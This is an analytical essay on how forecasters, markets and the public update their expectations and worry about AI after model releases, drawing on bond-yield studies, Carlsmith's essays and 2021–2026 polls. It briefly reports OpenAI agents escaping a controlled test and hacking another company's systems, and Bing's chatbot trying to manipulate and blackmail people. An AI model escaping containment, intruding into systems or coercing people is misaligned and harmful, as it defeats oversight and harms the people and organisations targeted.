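His own list of updates is unusually careful. It names five developments that made him expect AGI sooner, including useful agents arriving about a year earlier than he might have guessed and AI revenue growing faster than almost anyone had expected. METR's time horizons doubled every four months, which impressed him but did not change his forecast, because he had expected it. Models were still poor at messy work such as running a café, which made him expect AGI somewhat later. At a café in Stockholm, an AI manager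 ordered 120 eggs although there was no way to cook them. Overall, he moved his expected date about one year earlier.

Two of Wiblin's examples show how easy it is to read too much into one result. In January, he had argued that AI was becoming uneconomic because recent gains relied on letting models think for longer. He largely withdrew this after Redwood Research found that the cost of successful AI work on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the human cost. Then Claude Mythos Preview seemed to deliver six months of progress in three. If that pace had continued, AGI would have arrived twice as fast, but progress returned to the old rate with Anthropic's next model. Wiblin now thinks the jump probably came from training a much larger model. He expects a similar jump every year or two, whenever a company trains a new largest model, with progress at the old rate in between.

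The shift towards later dates in 2025 and back again in 2026 looks like excess movement, but we can't test whether it was, because Wiblin described his expectations in words rather than as probabilities. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027, and by July he found that "imaginable". One person might use "imaginable" to mean 5% and another to mean 25%.

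### What market prices can show

Share prices give a dated record of investors' expectations, but they combine beliefs about AI progress with beliefs about chip demand and competition. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell sharply in January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Because R1 was impressive for its cost, investors may have expected AI companies to need fewer of Nvidia's chips or to face more competition, without concluding that AI progress was slower than they had thought.

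Government bonds avoid some of this problem because their payments don't depend on any AI company's profits. If people expect AI to make them much richer, or fear that it will kill them, they have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) examined US bond yields, the returns investors get from holding bonds, around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

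Long-term bond yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After allowing for the many kinds of bond they tested, they found that chance would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time in the shorter window around each release and 13% of the time in the longer one. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases when Metaculus' forecast date for general AI moved earlier, with no significant change around the 13 when it moved later.

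Most of these releases were later gains, such as GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, so the result is evidence that investors had not fully priced them in. What investors learned from them is much less clear. In a simple economic model, each release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or made an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or limitless abundance, slightly less likely. Both would be odd responses to good news about AI. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, questions whether falling yields mean lower growth. Kung and his colleagues argue that AI could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Another possibility is that AI enriches wealthy people who save much of their income, which raises demand for bonds.

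The study also doesn't show that investors reacted by the right amount. If yields reliably fell around releases, investors could have profited by buying bonds beforehand, and their buying would have removed the pattern. They may not have noticed the pattern in only three years, or it may be partly luck. Yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the typical release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

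Share prices showed no comparable pattern. The S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved around releases as they did around random dates, so Nvidia's fall after R1 looks like an exception. The kind of model may also matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) used a similar method and, as Andrews and Farboodi report, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, such as DeepSeek's, which anyone could download.

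We can learn even less from a single release. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and nobody could separate the effects of the two on bonds that week. The averages still hold when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any one date, but a journalist explaining one day's prices has no other dates to check against.

### Forecasting before the release

The best way to judge an update is to decide in advance what it should be. Before a release, a forecaster can write down a probability for each range of results and what they would believe after seeing each one. This protects them from hindsight bias and from the mood in the week after the release. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had recorded his 2019 and 2021 timelines as probabilities, so he could write in March 2026 that the world was around the 90th percentile of those timelines, presumably at the fast end.

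It also helps to forecast the probability that an ability will arrive by a fixed date. The movement test works on these probabilities, whereas a median arrival date moves later just because time passes. Writing a scenario can help forecasters find the right questions. In August 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a story about the years up to 2026 that anticipated AI assistants and models that write notes to themselves before answering. He also expected far more AI propaganda than he thinks appeared. He told Clara Collier in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that stories like this complement dated probabilities but can't replace them. He found some of his own predictions too vague to score.

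An accountant who wants to know when AI will be able to prepare small companies' accounts without supervision might keep three forecasts. The first is that AI can do the job at least sometimes. She is 98% sure of this because she has seen it happen, so another success would barely change her forecast. The second is how well the next model will do on her old files, of which the best current model gets 60% right. The third is a 40% chance that some model will get 99% of them right by the end of 2028.

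Before the next release, she writes down the following table.

| Next model's score on her files | Chance of this result | Her credence in 99% by the end of 2028 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 30% | 20% |
| 70% to 85% | 45% | 40% |
| Above 85% | 25% | 64% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is 40%, which matches her present credence. In her first draft she put 80% in the bottom row, which made the average 44%. She had to decide whether she was too excited about a good result or too pessimistic today, and she lowered the 80% to 64%.

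If the new model scores 88%, she should raise her credence to 64%, even if her colleagues say the result was obvious. She should not go higher, even if newspapers say accountancy is finished. If the model scores 78%, she should stay at 40%, although it is much better than the old one. If it scores 65%, she should lower her credence to 20%, although that is still an improvement on the old model.

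## How public worry about AI responds to demonstrations

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risk of catastrophe from AI, found that his own numbers did not match how he really reacted to new models. In a 2023 essay, he describes a pattern he had seen around GPT-4. When people try a new model, many who hadn't worried that AI might destroy humanity become much more worried. This makes sense for people who hadn't expected AI to improve so fast. Carlsmith had expected it, but when he tried one of the new models, part of him still reacted as if to a fire alarm.

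### The head and the gut

Carlsmith says he had expected the progress intellectually, but his gut feeling changed only when he encountered it directly. When he first heard about AI risk, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later decided that the argument was strong, but he still couldn't picture the danger. He once asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group, how to imagine AI killing people, and they answered "whirling knives". For a long time he took his lack of gut-level worry as a sign that the argument might be wrong.

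Carlsmith trusts that calm less now because his gut has repeatedly reacted to things he already knew. In April 2023, researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town who organised a Valentine's Day party. After the paper came out, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to seeing something like this, so the paper should barely have moved him. This is almost the opposite of hindsight bias, since he had expected the result and was surprised anyway.

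He works through an example with a future model. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their credence today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

GPT-6 doesn't exist yet, so it doesn't frighten people. When asked for their credence in an AI disaster, they go by that feeling and say 10%. But if they think there's an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be scary-smart and raise their credence to 50%, their beliefs are inconsistent, because their credence today should then be at least 40%.

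Carlsmith shows how such a person could lose money. Suppose they guess, without feeling much, that a scary-smart GPT-6 would put them at 20%. They agree that if GPT-6 does turn out that way, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe. At 20% the ticket is worth $20, so this looks like a profit of $10. Then GPT-6 arrives, their credence goes to 50%, and they have to sell for $30 something they now value at $50. (He sets aside the question of how anyone would collect.)

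Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In an earlier report he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that developers would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 8%, which is the chance of catastrophe he was implicitly predicting he would give once such AI existed. When he imagined facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more worried than that.

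### When growing worry is reasonable

Worry can also grow predictably without any mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace of AI Impacts in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is therefore 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. You will probably pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. The other 20% of the time, you will see the sign and your estimate will fall to zero.

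Someone who thinks human-level AI will probably arrive, but will probably be safe, is in a similar position to the boat passenger. They can expect to grow more worried as capable new models rule out the possibility that progress will stall. However, the passenger's estimate rises by only two percentage points. For it to rise to 50%, they would have to learn something about the size of the waterfall, which they can't learn from a river that looks just as they predicted. The example also assumes that nobody can hear whether a waterfall is large until they are nearly over it. Carlsmith thinks there will probably be some earlier clues about whether AI is dangerous, though perhaps not enough.

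A harder question is whether to trust the later, frightened self. A man with a phobia of flying knows that once he is on board he will think a crash much more likely, and he would be foolish to adopt that estimate in advance. But Carlsmith would trust a soldier at the front over a distant journalist about what a casualty means. On AI, he mostly sides with his future self, who will have more information. If he meets an advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he thinks he should trust that later reaction too.

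Someone who uses a new model can learn a lot about what it does, unlike a passenger, who learns nothing about crash rates by sitting down. But people are most likely to overestimate a system's reliability when they first use it, as Karpathy did after his perfect ride in a Waymo. Their gut feelings therefore probably deserve more trust after a month of ordinary use than on the first evening. After a month there is also a different danger, because people "get used to stuff fast", as Carlsmith acknowledges. A machine that once sounded terrifying can seem harmless just because its user is at home in familiar surroundings.

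### The arrival of a real GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. To test Carlsmith's prediction properly, a pollster would have had to ask the same people how likely they thought a catastrophe was, once in August and again several weeks after the release. The polls published that autumn reported the share of the public holding a given view, and many had no earlier figure for comparison.

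Reuters and Ipsos came closest to a before-and-after comparison. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes their online poll of 1,277 American adults, which ended on 20 September. Of those polled, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked the question in March. If the August sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

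Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026, 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. When Quinnipiac asked again from 24 to 27 September, three weeks after Astra's release, the figure was 53%. This fall, like the slight rise in the other measure, is within the margin of error, so neither change shows that Astra frightened the public.

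Other polls found widespread fear but did not show whether it had grown. Quinnipiac's September release led with the finding that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults, carried out for Politico from 13 to 15 September, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast".

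It is even harder to tell how much experts' worry changed. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity. The Straits Times reported that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade. These statements don't show what either of them believed in August. They also make the polls harder to interpret, because 69% of Reuters and Ipsos's respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Even if worry rose in September, the warnings could have caused the rise as easily as Astra.

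### Concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center has asked the same question over a longer period. It asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table gives the results for all six rounds, newest first (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Interviews | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
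|---|---|---|---|
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 31 July – 6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 1–7 November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |

Almost all of the increase came in less than eight months. The December 2022 interviews began 12 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and concern had hardly moved, perhaps because most people had not tried it yet. By the following August, concern had risen by 14 points. OpenAI released GPT-4 in between, and Carlsmith, in an essay from the same months, describes Microsoft's Bing chatbot trying to manipulate and blackmail people, and worried experts signing open letters and leaving their jobs. Because all of this happened between two rounds of the poll, the results can't show which events mattered most.

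Measured concern then stayed level for three years, during which developers released o1, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Pew's question is badly suited to detecting a later rise, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 gives the same answer both times. The public may have reacted strongly to the first demonstrations and ignored the later gains, but these results can't establish that.

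Although the total stayed level after 2023, opinion about AI moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30, but fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Samples of one age group are smaller and noisier, but differences of 12 or 13 points are too large to dismiss.

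A second series shows a different pattern. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), written with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. We would expect the fall if people were getting used to AI, since the models improved greatly in those two years. But habituation doesn't explain the 2026 rise. Whether the alarm of 2023 lasted therefore depends partly on which survey question we look at.

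### Demonstrations, warnings and jobs

The polls with two or more comparable rounds give some clues about what moves people. In this table the most recent result comes first.

| Question | Latest | Previous | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 53% (Sept 2026) | 55% (March 2026) | 44% (April 2025) |
| Gallup and Bentley: AI does more harm than good | 39% (2026) | 31% (2025) | 40% (2023) |
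| Pew Research Center: AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 71% (June 2026) | 64% (Aug 2024) | |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: workers concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 30% (March 2026) | 21% (April 2025) | 24% (May 2023) |

The largest recent rise in the table, from 44% to 55%, had happened by March 2026. That was before Astra, and months before OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Quinnipiac found no further increase when it asked the question again after both events. Incidents may still have raised other kinds of worry, such as fear of cyberattacks.

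Worry about jobs rose over roughly the same period. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The increase is clearest among young adults, many of whom are looking for a first job. Pew found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

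This suggests that people respond more to what they think AI will do to their lives than to what it can do in a demonstration. The evidence is only circumstantial, because capable coding agents spread in the same months and may have caused some of the worry about jobs. Still, public beliefs about ability changed surprisingly little. Gallup asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI was better or worse than people at various tasks. The share who said "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. On every task, more people still said "worse" than "better".

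In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast. The majority's answer is the opposite of what we would expect from hindsight bias, which makes people think they saw events coming. People who follow AI closely may be the most likely to feel that later gains were expected.

### Widespread concern with low priority

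Forecasters have overestimated how much the public would care about AI. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, they predicted what share of Americans would name the advancement of computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI reports that the share was about 0.4% in late 2024 and that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%. It reached roughly 0.6%. A few forecasters had expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and fears about safety would make AI a top public concern.

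These respondents underestimated AI revenue by almost half, so they did not overestimate everything. Three quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outdo humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, and they may have assumed that others would soon share their fears. Epoch AI's writer suspects instead that many people picked a small round number without much thought.

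Gallup (2026) asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. This sets a very high bar for registering worry about AI, since someone can be frightened of AI and still answer inflation. The percentages also represent very few people, since 0.6% of a sample of 1,000 is six. Even so, Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows technology at 1% or less in every month from April to September 2026, so neither the summer's incidents nor Astra made it a leading national concern.

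A poll with a lower bar found a similar pattern. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't name AI, so more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction thought at least two other issues mattered more.

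Carlsmith's distinction offers one explanation. These voters may believe in the risk much as he did for years, without the belief having much effect on what they feel or do. They may also be expressing dislike of AI companies, or agreeing with a statement they had never considered before the pollster read it out. The 27% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how many voters would give extinction a high probability in a forecast.

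### Contact with AI

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that overall concern about AI stayed level from 2024 to 2026, while the share of American adults using chatbots rose from a third to about half. This suggests that contact with capable AI doesn't frighten people in general. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, but this may be because worried people read more about AI.

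An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning what people see. The Stanford experiments randomly assigned people to read about either AI or trees, but they measured which traits people consider human, and reading a news article isn't the same as watching a machine work. A more direct test would ask people how likely they think various AI abilities and dangers are, show them a model attempting a task, and ask again the same day and a month later to see whether any change lasted. One group could watch the best of ten attempts, another a typical attempt, and a third something unrelated. If Carlsmith is right about gut reactions, even people who had correctly predicted what the model would do should become more worried.

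### Whether ChatGPT was a fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, claimed that no event would serve as a fire alarm for it. People who smell smoke often look at their neighbours, see them sitting calmly, and stay put. When a fire alarm rings, everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

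The best evidence that ChatGPT was such an alarm is the 14-point rise in Pew's figures in the months after its launch. A few years earlier, Carlsmith and a colleague had built a simple model of AI progress that included a "wake-up", the point at which the world would start to take AI seriously. He thinks that if they could have seen 2023, they would have called it the wake-up, although he expected more waking up to come.

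After ChatGPT came out, Google declared a "Code Red" and the head of Microsoft announced that "the race starts today". Gwern's comparison with Sputnik fits this reaction better than a fire alarm does, because Sputnik led Americans to build rockets faster, whereas a fire alarm makes people leave the building. Yudkowsky would be wrong if he meant that no event could shift public opinion, but he was largely right that ChatGPT would not produce agreement to act.

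The events of September 2026 look more like an alarm in his sense. According to Blaze Media, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that it was time to pace AI development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. People can call for caution much more easily without looking foolish when those building the technology are doing so. That signal came from insiders' warnings, however, and it is too early to tell whether anyone will act on it.

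### Warnings that depend on demonstrations

If people mostly react to first demonstrations, campaigners who rely on each new model to raise public concern will often be disappointed. The most dangerous improvement may be a later gain in reliability. An AI that breaks into a company network in one attempt out of ten makes a good news story. One that succeeds in nine out of ten is a far greater threat, but it will seem familiar to most people.

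Carlsmith's reasoning suggests asking people in advance how they would react to a demonstration. A safety official could ask legislators today what they would do if an AI agent could reliably break into a defended network, and how likely they think that is within three years. A legislator who would pass emergency rules, and thinks the ability is quite likely by then, has a reason to start drafting now. People who say they will worry once experts do can similarly be asked how likely that is. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who would raise their probability of catastrophe to 1% if a respected journal published the case for it. If they think there is a 10% chance of that publication, their probability should already be 0.1% or higher.

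A striking demonstration may still be the only way to make people feel a risk, which tempts campaigners to pick the most frightening output or hide how much help the model had. Suppose one in ten suspected dangers is real, and a group raises the alarm over 90% of the real ones. If it also raises the alarm over 5% of the harmless ones, a listener who hears the alarm should be 67% sure the danger is real. If it does so over 60% of the harmless ones, the listener should be only 14% sure. Listeners would then learn almost nothing from the group's future warnings, including the true ones.

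Campaigners can reduce this risk by reporting how many attempts the model made, what help it received and how often it failed. They also need to say what would reassure them. Carlsmith once overheard someone say that he would let experiments raise his concern, but would let only theoretical arguments reduce it. That breaks the martingale property, which requires that a test that could raise a credence must also be able to lower it.
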